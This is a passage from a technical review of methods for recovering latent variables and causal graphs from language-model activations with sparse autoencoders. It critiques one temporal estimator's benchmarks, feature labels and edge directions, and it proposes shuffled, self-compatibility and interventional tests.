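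These correlations show that the changes are consistent, but not that the method found the right latents. A random linear map to 3,072 dimensions would preserve a similarity of 0.86 to within about 0.005, so almost any linear encoding of the original activations will change consistently if the activations do. The test needs the same correlations for the raw activations and for a random map. Measuring how much of each change falls on a single latent would also be useful, since a correct latent for gender should account for most of the change from "king" to "queen". A smaller flaw is that two of the tense pairs in the word list, "read, read" and "cut, cut", have no difference to correlate if the network processes each word on its own.

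The estimator performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on SAEBench, as Song and colleagues had expected. Absorption measures how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead, so lower scores are better.

| Score | Song and colleagues' estimator | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.0108 | 0.0110 | 0.0097 |
| Sparse probing | 0.6736 | 0.6555 | 0.7141 |
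| Absorption | 0.0139 | 0.0141 | 0.0280 |
| AutoInterp | 0.6883 | 0.6791 | 0.6822 |

The AutoInterp differences are too small to be reliable, judging by the measurement noise that Chanin found for another SAE. TopK outperforms the estimator on probing by slightly more than noise would explain.

Two details make the comparison hard to interpret. The estimator's four scores exactly match a row in the appendix captioned as results for Gemma-2-2B, using a version of the method with only instantaneous relations. If the caption is right, the estimator's scores above come from a different language model and a version with no lagged graph. Song and colleagues also report a statistical test in which the three methods' reconstruction losses were equivalent to within 0.001. But the ReLU and TopK losses in the table differ by 0.0013, so the test must have used other measurements.

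None of these scores depends on $B$ or $M$, so they could all stay the same if someone replaced the graph with random numbers after training.

### Features with several meanings

For the case studies, Song and colleagues took the 100 largest entries of each matrix, ran 10,000 texts through the model, and labelled each feature from the tokens on which its activation exceeded 3.0. Many of the resulting edges are easy to understand. For instance, nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" precede nouns such as "brands" with a coefficient of 0.81, and a feature for months has an instantaneous edge to a feature for full dates.

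The labels become less convincing when compared across the paper. Its tables list 25 relations between 32 features, and eleven of these features appear more than once. Only one of the eleven, the "appeals" feature 2579, has the same meaning throughout. Some of the others are:

| Feature | Labels in different relations or examples |
|---|---|
| 1124 | adjectives in formal usage, such as "fast"; a UTF encoding label |
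| 1657 | words for official matters, such as "senate"; tags such as "!DOCTYPE" |
| 1856 | a technical error message; the volume number in a case citation; "license" in code |
| 2592 | a geographical location; "decision" and "observance"; "research"; "magazine"; "module" |
| 2623 | a geographical location; words that follow "default"; "https" |
| 227 | an appellate citation; "research" with nearby nouns; "https" with "://" |

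The edge between features 1657 and 1124 also changes direction. Feature 1657 precedes 1124 with the "senate" label but follows it with the XML labels. A lagged graph can contain edges in both directions, though it would be a strange coincidence for them to link two unrelated pairs of concepts.

The five instantaneous relations in the appendix give feature 2592 three meanings within one table. If the tables came from different training runs, their feature numbers would be unrelated, but that can't explain the differences within a table. It seems more likely that these features respond to many kinds of text and that the researchers chose the label that best fitted each edge. This makes it easy to find a sensible interpretation of an edge, since two features with five meanings each offer 25 combinations.

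It also counts against the claim of identifiability, because under the theorem each feature should correspond to one true latent, and "research", "magazine" and "module" don't seem to describe one variable. The true latents may not be human concepts, but then a label that makes sense isn't evidence of recovery either. Song and colleagues say they did not cherry-pick their examples, but they don't report how many of the 100 largest entries made sense. It would be better to label every feature before looking at its edges, and to include randomly paired features in the blind comparison suggested earlier for random directions.

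### The direction of instantaneous edges

All eight instantaneous relations in the tables run from a higher-numbered feature to a lower-numbered one: 2208 to 227, 1714 to 80, 1582 to 363, 2341 to 1856, 2592 to 227, 80 and 2208, and 2623 to 227. If the directions were independent and equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The relations aren't fully independent because some share features, but the 17 lagged relations show no such pattern, with 12 running from a lower-numbered feature to a higher-numbered one and five the other way.

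An imposed order would explain the difference. Song and colleagues mention a lower-triangular $\hat M$ only for their synthetic data, but the loss doesn't keep the instantaneous graph acyclic, so they need another way to do it. By their equation, though, a lower-triangular matrix has edges from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and the instantaneous edges in the tables run the other way. Either the matrix was upper triangular, or someone read its rows as causes and its columns as effects. In the second case, every instantaneous arrow in the tables is reversed, and the lagged edges are too if the same mistake affected $B$. Checking the released code could show which happened.

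If the order was imposed, the data determined only whether two features are linked, so the edge from month to full date would not be evidence that months causally precede full dates.

These edges may exist only because an overcomplete dictionary has split one concept between two features. In all five relations from the appendix, both features respond to the same word, such as "research" alone and "research" with the nouns around it. Some coefficients are also tiny, and the one for months and dates is only 0.02. The estimator would return a nearly empty $\hat M$ if it had found the solution that has no instantaneous edges and fits the synthetic data equally well.

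### Predicting held-out text

Researchers can test a lagged graph on text that wasn't used to fit it. They freeze the encoder and the matrices, predict each token's latents from those of earlier tokens, and convert the prediction back into an activation. They should measure the error on activations, because an encoder could achieve a low error on latents by producing ones that are easy to predict. They should also compare the error with that of a model that has only self-edges, which predicts each latent from its own earlier values. Many features persist from one token to the next, so only an improvement over that model supports edges between different features. Song and colleagues report how much noise the graph leaves unexplained during training, but not this comparison.

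Held-out prediction exposes edges that fit accidents of the training text. Plotting the held-out error by position can also show whether a single pair of matrices is adequate for a whole document. The SAE variant that Lubana and colleagues propose would be a useful comparison, because it splits each activation into a remainder and a part predictable from the context, which it predicts with an attention layer. The attention weights adapt to the text, so the gap between this variant's error and that of a fixed $B$ would indicate how much the fixed matrix misses.

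Mixed latents pass this test. If the encoder returns $Cz_t$ and the graph becomes $CBC^{-1}$, the predicted activations are the same. False edges that come from a missing common cause also improve the test result. In the earlier example of two narrow latents driven by one broad latent, each narrow latent's own past explains 20% of its variance on new data. Adding the false edge from the other narrow latent raises this to 27%.

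### Shuffled controls

Another check is to break the order of the text and see whether the relations disappear. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) applied this check to the persistence of single features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how long activation along a feature's direction stays elevated after the feature fires. Their control text joined sentences from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed the coherence between them.

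The elevation faded roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural text and about 0.9 in the control. These exponents imply that at 64 tokens, about 26% of the elevation seen at one token remains in natural text, compared with about 2% in the control. Part of a feature's contribution therefore depends on the document continuing.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether feature activations from earlier tokens improve an SAE's reconstruction of the current token. They took an ordinary SAE's reconstruction and added each feature's activation from $\tau$ tokens earlier, multiplied by a weight fitted for that feature. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others. On Pythia-160M, adding activations from the previous token removed 0.89% of the remaining error for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.61% for a Matryoshka SAE. At a distance of 32 tokens, the reductions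 were 0.22% and 0.13%. On Gemma-2-2B, the reduction fell from about 0.4% at one token to 0.02% at 16. When the earlier activations came from the control text, the reconstruction became slightly worse.

These gains are small partly because the SAE already has information about the current token, so they don't measure how predictable the activation is from context alone. Each weight also connects a feature only with its own past, so the experiment supports self-edges (a nonzero diagonal in $B$) but provides no evidence for an edge from "appeals" to "affirmed".

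The model that Luo and colleagues propose builds in the same restriction. In a Persistent SAE, each feature $j$ has a state

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is its sparse activation on the current token. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from these states, and training sets $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. On the share of variance explained, it did about as well as ordinary SAEs, with 0.93 against 0.94 for BatchTopK on Pythia and 0.73 for both on Gemma.

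Luo and colleagues also checked the learned coefficients against persistence measured directly from the activations. They sorted the features into five groups by $\lambda_j$ and found that features in groups with higher values persisted longer. Researchers could check an edge between two features in the same way, by comparing its coefficient with how often one feature follows the other at each distance. This would expose coefficients that are artefacts of the penalty or the optimiser.

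The meaning of a shuffled control depends on what is shuffled. Suppose 1% of documents are appellate opinions, and two features each fire on 10% of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Within an opinion they fire independently, so neither affects the other. Regressing one on an earlier value of the other still gives a coefficient of about 0.1 at every lag, because both features fire only in appellate opinions. Taking the earlier activations from another document removes this coefficient, but shuffling the activations within each document leaves it unchanged. Researchers therefore need both controls. The part of a coefficient that remains after shuffling within documents comes from the document as a whole, and only the rest depends on the order of the tokens.

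Some of the edges that Song and colleagues report could be of this kind. They observe that the coefficients from nationality adjectives to nouns contribute consistently across the 20-token window. A shared topic would produce an even spread like this, whereas grammar should put most of the weight on the next token or two, where the noun usually is. They also note that strongly linked features tend to fire in very similar contexts.

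Song and colleagues could run a shuffled control with little extra work, because the software that supplied the activations shuffles them by default and they had to switch this off to keep the tokens in order. Training once with shuffling on would give a lag matrix with no information about token order. Labelling its largest entries in the same way would show how many convincing lagged edges the procedure finds when there are none. The control would not help with $M$, because shuffling whole tokens preserves every relation within a token.

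### Graphs on overlapping subsets

Contradictions between an estimator's own outputs can also reveal errors when the true graph is unknown. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara et al., 2024) proposes running a causal discovery algorithm on several overlapping subsets of the variables and checking whether the resulting graphs could all be parts of one larger graph. In the paper's example, two subsets both contain $X$ and $Y$ but differ in a third variable. The algorithm infers from one subset that $X$ causes $Y$ and from the other that $Y$ causes $X$, so at least one of the two results must be wrong.

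The comparison has to allow for missing variables. Suppose that latent 1 raises latent 2 by 0.5 after five tokens, and latent 2 raises latent 3 by 0.6 after seven. If a researcher removes latent 2 and estimates the graph again, an edge from latent 1 to latent 3 should appear at a lag of twelve tokens, with a coefficient of 0.3. If the removed variable instead causes two others, the correct smaller graph has a two-headed edge between them to show that they share a hidden cause. The graphical version of the score is the average SHD between the graph estimated from each subset and the one the full graph implies for that subset, so zero is best. Another version compares the causal effects that the graphs imply.

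Faller and colleagues tested the effect-based score on 100 simulated datasets with an algorithm that allows for hidden causes. Many of the graphs were incompatible even though the data satisfied the algorithm's assumptions. The score had a correlation of 0.52 with the SHD from the true graph, after adjusting for that graph's density. Using the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm gave the better graph for 68% of datasets and the worse one for 28%. The score is therefore a useful but noisy guide, and Faller and colleagues offer no threshold below which a graph is good enough.

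The method assumes independent samples of known variables, so it must be applied carefully to latents recovered from a time series. The simplest way is to keep the encoder fixed and re-estimate only the graph on random subsets of features. This exposes edges that depend on which other features are included. Long chains can cause false alarms, since two edges with lags of 15 tokens imply a combined lag of 30, which is outside a 20-token window. Because the encoder is fixed, the check does not test the latents themselves, and mixed latents can still produce graphs that agree with each other.

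An estimator can also pass this check by giving compatible answers regardless of the data. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that always sorts the variables by a simple rule, connects every pair in that order and adds a possible hidden cause to each pair. Its graphs never conflict because they imply nothing that could be contradicted. A triangular $\hat M$ has a milder form of this problem. If the features keep the same numbering in every subset, the directions of the instantaneous edges always agree, whatever the data.

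### Causes that lie outside the graph

Self-compatibility checks can sometimes detect a common cause that is missing from every subset. Suppose the broad latent from the earlier example drives eight narrow ones. If the estimator is given only two of them, the estimated coefficients between them are 0.3. If it is given all eight, every coefficient falls to 0.1, because each narrow latent is then only one of eight that carry information about the broad latent. With an edge threshold of 0.2, the false edge appears in the two-latent graph but not in the eight-latent graph, so the check detects a conflict. With a threshold of 0.05, the edge appears in both graphs and the check finds no conflict. Coefficients that grow when other features are removed are therefore worth reporting even if the graphs match.

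A more direct approach is to add an estimate of the broad latent to the model, and the slow features of a Persistent SAE are good candidates. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear classifier to identify each token's subject. The features with the highest $\lambda_j$ worked nearly as well as features selected using the subject labels. In another test, Gemma-2-2B processed records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a hidden malicious instruction. A classifier trained at the end of the instruction still detected it up to 350 tokens later, and slow features retained the signal better than fast ones.

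The features' own memory is unlikely to explain all of this. Among the examples listed for Gemma, the most persistent feature has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.92, so its state halves about every eight tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that the language model retains the context and keeps reactivating the same features. In that case, a graph restricted to sparse features leaves out part of what causes a feature to fire again.

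Adding an estimate of the broad latent removes false edges only if the estimate is accurate. In the two-latent example, an estimate whose error has a variance of 0.1 lowers the false coefficient from 0.30 to 0.07. If the error variance is 1, as large as the variance of the broad latent, the coefficient falls only to 0.23. Adding the estimate can also remove a real edge, for example if "appeals" leads the network to represent the text as an appellate opinion, and this raises the probability it assigns to "affirmed". The edges that remain are somewhat more credible, but part of the common cause may lie outside the network. The judge had decided to affirm before writing either word, and the activations on the earlier tokens may not contain that decision.

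## Interventional tests on language models

Only an intervention, not a statistical check, can test whether a network uses the latents and edges that a method recovers. In a transformer, editing the cause at one token can't reveal its effect at a later token within the same layer, so testing a lagged edge requires a different experiment.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose feature $j$ has activation $a_j$ on some token and direction $d_j$. Three kinds of edit are common, and each adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the activation vector $x$:

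| Edit | New vector | Effect on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | $x - a_j d_j$ | removes it |
| Patching | $x + (a_j^* - a_j)\,d_j$ | gives it the value $a_j^*$ that it has in another text |
| Steering | $x + \alpha d_j$ | adds an amount $\alpha$ chosen by the experimenter |

The later layers then run as usual on the edited vector. Because the edit changes the vector along only one direction, it preserves the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct. Patching can also replace a larger part of the activation, up to the whole vector.

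Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on a feature in cases where the feature is naturally active. Steering tests whether adding the feature is enough to produce a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that passes the steering test a control handle. Such a direction may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the network doesn't normally use. Finding a direction that makes answers more polite therefore doesn't show that the network has a politeness variable.

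### Why a same-layer edit has no effect

Joshi and colleagues describe a network as a chain in which each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. With the tokens written out, the vector for token $t$ at layer $l$ is

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Attention is the part of $F_l$ that uses earlier tokens, and it uses their vectors from layer $l-1$. Since $F_l$ takes no vectors from layer $l$ as input, editing a latent at layer $l$ has exactly zero effect on every latent at the same layer in later tokens, provided the text is fixed.

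An edge in $B$ must therefore come from something else. It may come from the text, because writers who mention an appeal often go on to write "affirmed", and each word activates its own latent. It may also come from a shared cause in lower layers. Attention below layer $L$ can copy information about "appeals" from token 3 to token 15, so that one lower-layer activation affects both latents in layer $L$. Joshi and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that activations at one layer predict refusals only because an earlier layer encodes a concept that affects both.

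A toy two-layer network separates the two origins. A latent in layer 1 is 1 at token 3 if the word there is "appeals", and the "appeals" latent in layer 2 copies this value. The "affirmed" latent in layer 2 at token 15 equals 1 if the word there is "affirmed", plus 0.4 if attention detects "appeals" twelve tokens earlier. In the training text, token 15 is "affirmed" in 20% of texts with "appeals" at token 3, and in no other texts. Regressing the "affirmed" latent on the "appeals" latent therefore gives $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$, with 0.2 from the text and 0.4 from attention. This is the coefficient in the original two-latent example.

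The table shows the average change in the "affirmed" latent when an experimenter removes "appeals" in different ways. The values for cases where the network generates the later tokens rest on the assumption that the network reproduces the frequencies of the training text and predicts "affirmed" from the layer-2 latent alone.

| What the experimenter removes | Later tokens | Change in "affirmed" latent, layer 2 |
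|---|---|---|
| "appeals" latent in layer 2 | fixed | 0 |
| "appeals" latent in layer 1 | fixed | −0.4 |
| the word "appeals" | fixed | −0.4 |
| "appeals" latent in layer 2 | written by the network | −0.2 |
| the word "appeals" | written by the network | −0.6 |

Only the last experiment reproduces the coefficient in $B$. A regression on ordinary text can't separate the 0.4 from the 0.2, so a network that copies nothing between these tokens could produce the same regression coefficient.

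Song and colleagues describe their results as "revealing information flow pathways during text generation", but they fitted their graph to existing text. A lagged edge within one layer can't be such a pathway by itself, because the latent in layer $L$ at one token can affect layer $L$ at a later one only through a token the network generates in between.

Instantaneous edges have a similar problem. If we ignore the TopK filter, the encoder is linear, so adding $\delta d_j$ to an activation changes recovered latent $i$ by $\delta\, e_i \cdot d_j$, where $e_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder. This change depends on the encoder and decoder but not on $M$. If there are as many latents as dimensions and reconstruction is perfect, the change is zero whenever $i \neq j$.

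### Experiments that can still work

The simplest test is to edit the text, for example by changing "Court of Appeals" to "Court of Claims". This can reveal effects through the network and, if the network then writes the continuation, through the text as well. But the edit changes everything the network computes from the word, so it can't show that the recovered latent causes any of these effects.

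Editing a lower layer while the text stays fixed shows whether the network carries information between the two tokens. The experimenter runs the network on the "Claims" version, saves the vectors at the changed token, and patches them into the "Appeals" run one layer at a time. The effect on layer $L$ at later tokens should shrink as the patch moves up, because attention in the layers below the patch has already copied the original information to those tokens. When the patch is at layer $L$ itself, the effect must be exactly zero, so a nonzero result there indicates a bug in the code.

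To test whether the network uses the latent, the experimenter can edit it in layer $L$ and measure an outcome at a higher layer, such as the probability that the network gives to the word "affirmed". A positive result shows that the source latent affects that outcome, but it doesn't confirm the edge as Song and colleagues define it, because the outcome isn't the recovered "affirmed" latent.

A latent in layer $L$ can affect layer $L$ at a later token only if the network generates text after the edit. The edit changes the layers above, which change the choice of word, and the new word then becomes input to the first layer. The edit has to stay in place throughout generation. It normally does, because software stores each token's attention keys and values for reuse, but it disappears if the software recomputes them from the text at every step.

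### A protocol for the "appeals" edge

Song and colleagues found an edge in Pythia-160M from "appeals" (feature 2579) to "affirmed" (feature 1594). To test it, an experimenter should first write down what the graph predicts. This requires the separate lag matrices, because the pooled matrix doesn't give the timing, and it requires adding up indirect paths. Suppose the direct coefficient is 0.6 at a lag of twelve tokens, "appeals" raises a latent for "judgment" by 0.5 after five tokens, and this latent raises "affirmed" by 0.4 after seven more. The graph then predicts a total effect of $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ when the later text is free to change.

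The experimenter next collects appellate opinions not used in training and cuts each one just after "Court of Appeals". The network continues each opinion for 20 tokens, once from the original and once from the "Court of Claims" version. The experimenter then applies the original encoder to both continuations and compares the "affirmed" latent at each lag. The average should include all continuations, because dropping those without "affirmed" would remove part of the effect.

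Text generated by Pythia-160M may not follow the same patterns as the Pile, so the experimenter should also estimate the lagged coefficients on the unedited continuations. If the "appeals" coefficient is 0.6 in the Pile but 0.2 in the unedited continuations, 0.2 is the fairer basis for a prediction.

To test the latent as well as the word, the experimenter ablates feature 2579 at the source token and repeats the generation. This should have a smaller effect than changing the word if lower layers also carry the information. The experimenter also keeps the text of the original opinions fixed and compares the log probability of "affirmed" at the preceding token with and without the ablation. Measuring the feature's activation on "affirmed" itself would be less sensitive, because the word is present in both runs and can activate the feature on its own.

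Sampling requires many continuations. If "affirmed" appears in 5% of the original continuations and 2% of the edited ones, reducing the standard error of the difference to half a percentage point takes about 2,700 continuations of each kind. The fixed-text measurement has no sampling noise, so it is better for a first pass over many edges.

Any large edit might disturb the network, so the ablation needs controls of the same size. One control uses 100 random directions, each scaled to the length of $a_j d_j$. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so it may barely overlap with the directions the network uses. A stricter control is another feature active on the same token, scaled to the same length. If ablating a feature for court names lowers the probability of "affirmed" just as much, the result isn't specific to "appeals".

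The experimenter also needs to test edges that the graph predicts are absent. They can keep "appeals" as the source and choose target features that have coefficients near zero but fire about as often as "affirmed" and in the same kinds of document. They can also test the reverse edge, from "affirmed" to "appeals", but only in texts where "affirmed" comes first, because an edit cannot affect earlier tokens.

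A single edge can pass by luck, so the main result should cover many edges. A sample of 200 might contain 100 of the largest, 50 of intermediate size and 50 near zero, excluding self-edges. The experimenter measures the average effect for each edge from $j$ to $i$, then computes the rank correlation across edges between these effects and $B_{ij}$, or the total effect if indirect paths matter. Both quantities should keep their signs, because an effect in the wrong direction counts against the graph. With no true relation and 200 independent edges, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.07. Edges that share a feature aren't independent, so it is safer to compare the result with correlations recomputed after shuffling the targets among the sources many times. This also accounts for features that respond strongly to any edit.

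Measurement noise limits the correlation. If two repetitions of the same measurements correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation for even a perfect graph is only about 0.71. The most informative baselines are the regression on ordinary SAE features and the plain lagged correlation between the two features. If either predicts the measured effects as well as $B$ does, estimating the graph during training has added nothing detectable by intervention.

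The linear model also predicts that ablating two sources together will change the target by the sum of their separate effects. This is worth checking because some edits to language models combine in this way and others don't, as Joshi and colleagues note.

If changing the word has no effect but a regression still finds the edge, a broader latent such as "this is an appellate opinion" probably explains it, since the rest of the opinion still shows what kind of document it is. If changing the word has the predicted effect but ablating the latent has none, the edge may describe the text correctly even though the network doesn't use this latent. If effects are as large for absent edges as for predicted ones, the features may matter, but the graph doesn't predict which effects occur. A compiled network would help calibrate the protocol because its weights determine which effects should exist.

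### What existing tests show

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an interventional test of a lagged graph recovered from a language model. Song and colleagues used steering vectors to check their concepts, but not the edges between them. Existing intervention studies mostly test variables rather than edges.

An experiment by Lubana and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B comes closest to a temporal test. They assigned words such as "apple" and "car" to the nine nodes of a 3 × 3 grid, took a random walk over the grid, and gave the network the list of words visited. After enough context, the network's next-word predictions followed the grid, although the network could only have learned the layout from the list. Their model predicts part of each activation from context, and a plot of that part also showed the grid.

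They then edited the last token of walks of different lengths, replacing its position in the plane where the grid was visible with that of a target node. If the network used this position, it should have predicted the target's neighbours next, which it did for four of the nine nodes. Editing the codes of ordinary SAEs had essentially no effect. According to the main text, only the predictable part allows such edits, but according to the appendix, two of the four nodes also responded to an edit of the remainder.

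The result is suggestive but needs a stronger baseline. Nodes have 2.7 neighbours on average, so a word chosen at random from the nine would be a neighbour of the target 30% of the time. If that alone counted as success, four or more of the nine nodes would pass by chance in about a quarter of experiments. Two nodes two steps apart share at least one neighbour, so an edit that does nothing can look partly right. Comparing the changes in all nine words' probabilities with those from random edits of the same size would show how much the edit achieves. The experiment edits and reads the same token, so it tests whether the network uses its current position on the grid, not whether one latent affects a later one.

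Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RAVEL, the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used. Its cause score is the share of edits that change the intended fact, such as the country Paris is in, to the new value. Its isolation score is the share of other facts that stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, for an average of 0.5. Replacing the whole vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo also averages about 0.5, because its cause score is near 1 and its isolation score is near 0. In causal editing tests of SAEs, the frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.554, barely more than making no edit, while their trained SAE scored 0.720. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, the score was 0.29, worse than making no edit, presumably because the edits corrupted answers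 that should have stayed the same.

RAVEL edits latents at the entity's token and reads the answer at a later token, so the edit can affect the answer only through the higher layers. A good score is therefore evidence that the network uses the edited latents, but RAVEL doesn't test for causal edges between them. A joint score can hide a trade-off between cause and isolation, so papers should report the two separately.

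Steering results for SAE features have been mixed. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering Gemma-2 models towards a given concept. Prompting for the concept worked better than any of the edits to the model, and SAE features were not competitive. This limits their usefulness for controlling models, though a feature can also fail at steering because other features have to change with it. Joshi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Miller and colleagues in which a penalty encouraging orthogonal features reduced interference between them during interventions.

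In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues define more exactly what it means for a concept to change behaviour. In their example, a language model is given a short biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The answer is yes for high-income occupations, no for low-income ones, and depends on gender for medium-income ones. Swapping one concept's value between two people is an interchange intervention. A concept distinguishes two classes of behaviour if swapping it turns one into the other for some pairs of people, and swapping any other single concept never does.

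By this definition, gender distinguishes the two medium-income classes, although swapping it has no effect on a lawyer's biography. A lagged edge could likewise have an effect only in certain documents. Averaging over all texts would make that edge look weak, so experimenters should also report how the effect varies between kinds of text.

Goyal and colleagues define swaps within an assumed model of the behaviour. Their method trains on activations and behaviour classes, without editing the language model. With two planted concepts and linear mixing, it reached an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder. This supports the claim that the method recovers the concepts under its assumptions, but testing whether a real network uses them still requires editing the network.

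Some researchers avoid the same-layer problem by drawing edges between layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs, which connect features in lower layers to features in higher ones, including features at later tokens. Editing a lower-layer feature can then affect a higher-layer one while the text stays fixed. An attribution graph describes the computation on a particular prompt, whereas $B$ describes regularities across many texts, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

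### How interventions mislead

An edit can create an activation that never occurs naturally. Suppose two latents have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 2 on some token. Ablating the first sets it to 0, its average value. But if the pair is Gaussian, the first latent has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44 when the second is 2, so 0 is more than four standard deviations below that mean. The output may change because this combination is unusual, even if the network never uses the first latent.

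Patching in values from real texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a realistic value can still clash with the rest of the activation. Experimenters can check whether the edited vector is unusual given the other latents, and repeat the edit at a quarter and half of its size. Under a linear model, the effect should shrink in proportion. An effect that appears only at full strength or above is weak evidence for a coefficient that describes ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues warn that a result may reflect a patch's source, strength or method of insertion, so experimenters need to vary these too.

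An edit can also produce the right output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons. The first neuron equals $x$ but doesn't affect the output. The second would contribute twice its value to the output, but it is always 0. The third equals $x$ and contributes its value unchanged.

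Suppose information from an input of 5 is patched into an input of 1, along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The hidden values for inputs 1 and 5 are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Their difference is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its component along the patched direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. Adding this component to the hidden values for input 1 gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the normal output for an input of 5, so the direction appears to represent $x$, although only the third neuron normally carries $x$ to the output. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron to change the second, which is normally inactive but can affect the output. Patching only the first or only the second neuron has no effect on the output.

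Makelov and colleagues also found this pattern in real networks, on factual recall and on choosing which name completes a sentence. They check for it by removing the part of a direction that does not affect later computation and testing whether the effect remains. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

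The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion, not about the arithmetic of the toy network. For a lagged graph, the risk of an illusion depends on how the experimenter chose the direction. A dormant direction hardly varies in natural activations, so including one in an SAE's features does little to reduce reconstruction error. A search for the direction with the largest effect on the output is more likely to find one. The protocol should therefore require choosing the feature before measuring its effect, and comparing that effect with how the output varies with the feature in unedited runs.

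An ablation can understate a latent's importance when later layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer can cause another to take over part of its function. Suppose an ablation directly lowers the log probability of "affirmed" by 0.5, and a later layer restores 0.4. The experimenter sees a drop of only 0.1 and may conclude that the latent hardly matters. Repeating the ablation with the later layers' contributions frozen at their original values would show the full drop of 0.5. Both numbers are worth reporting, because the first measures the net effect after compensation and the second measures the direct effect.

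Repetition in the text can hide an effect in the same way. An appellate opinion may mention "appeals" dozens of times, so if an experimenter ablates the feature at one mention, the network can still use the others. Ablating the feature at every mention tests whether the network depends on it anywhere in the document, but does not isolate a lag of twelve tokens. Short passages with a single mention are better for testing the timing.

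### Interventional and counterfactual claims

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three-level scheme to sort claims about networks. An associational claim describes what occurs together, such as a higher "affirmed" latent after "appeals". An interventional claim describes the average result of a change, such as fewer continuations with "affirmed" after an edit. A counterfactual claim describes what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether "affirmed" would still have appeared in a given opinion if the experimenter had removed "appeals". Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't automatically support a claim at the next level.

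Average rates do not determine how an edit would change a particular continuation. Suppose "affirmed" appears in 60% of continuations with "appeals" and in 30% after the edit. These rates are consistent with the edit removing "affirmed" from as few as half of the continuations that had it, or from all of them. If it removes the word from half, it adds it to none of the other continuations, and if it removes the word from all, it adds it to three quarters of the others.

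A counterfactual answer requires holding everything else about the case fixed. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a network completes with "Paris". Working out what the network would have written with the layer-5 activation from "The Colosseum is in" requires inferring the hidden factors behind the original run, then changing the activation while keeping those factors the same. They argue that standard patching changes the activation but lacks the causal model needed to infer the hidden factors and hold them fixed.

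This objection seems too strict for a single pass through a network without random components. The prompt and the weights determine the whole computation, so rerunning it with the edited activation shows what that network would have computed. The objection is stronger for generation, where the answer also depends on the random numbers used to choose words and how the sampler uses them. It is stronger still for claims about the world the text describes, since no edit to Pythia-160M can show what a judge would have written if there had been no appeal.

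Interventional tests also need to distinguish sufficient causes from necessary ones. If patching "appeals" into a text makes "affirmed" more likely, the latent is sufficient to raise the average probability of "affirmed" under those conditions. Other latents might have the same effect, and removing "appeals" might change nothing if they produce the effect instead. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing both insertion and removal. They treat the claim that a mechanism is the only one as a separate claim that requires ruling out alternatives.

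A pilot study compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported, most often because a paper described an interventional result in counterfactual terms. Language models did the labelling and agreed only moderately, and a more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowered the figure to 47%. The study measured how readers could interpret the wording and did not test whether the findings were wrong.

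## Agreement between training seeds

Researchers can also test recovery by retraining the estimator from different random starting weights and comparing the results. This test doesn't require known latents or edits to the language model. If the data determine the latents up to order and scale, two runs that both find the solution must return the same latents up to order and scale. If the runs disagree, either the latents aren't identifiable or at least one run has failed to find them.

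The size of a disagreement also limits how accurate the recovery can be. If the directions for "appeals" in two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart. At least one of them must then be 30 degrees or more from the true direction, so its cosine similarity with the true direction is at most 0.87. If the similarity between the runs is only 0.15, this limit drops to 0.76.

Agreement between seeds does not guarantee that the recovered latents are correct, because every run may make the same error. Principal component analysis, which returns the directions of greatest variance, is a simple example. If two independent latents have equal variance and true directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it returns the direction halfway between them and the direction perpendicular to that. Every run gives the same answer, but the cosine similarities with the true directions are 0.89 and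 0.45, an average of only 0.67.

With the temporal estimator of Song and colleagues, several seeds could similarly agree on a wrong solution, because a solution with no instantaneous edges fits their planted data as well as the true one does. A false edge caused by a missing common cause would also reappear in every run.

### Measuring agreement

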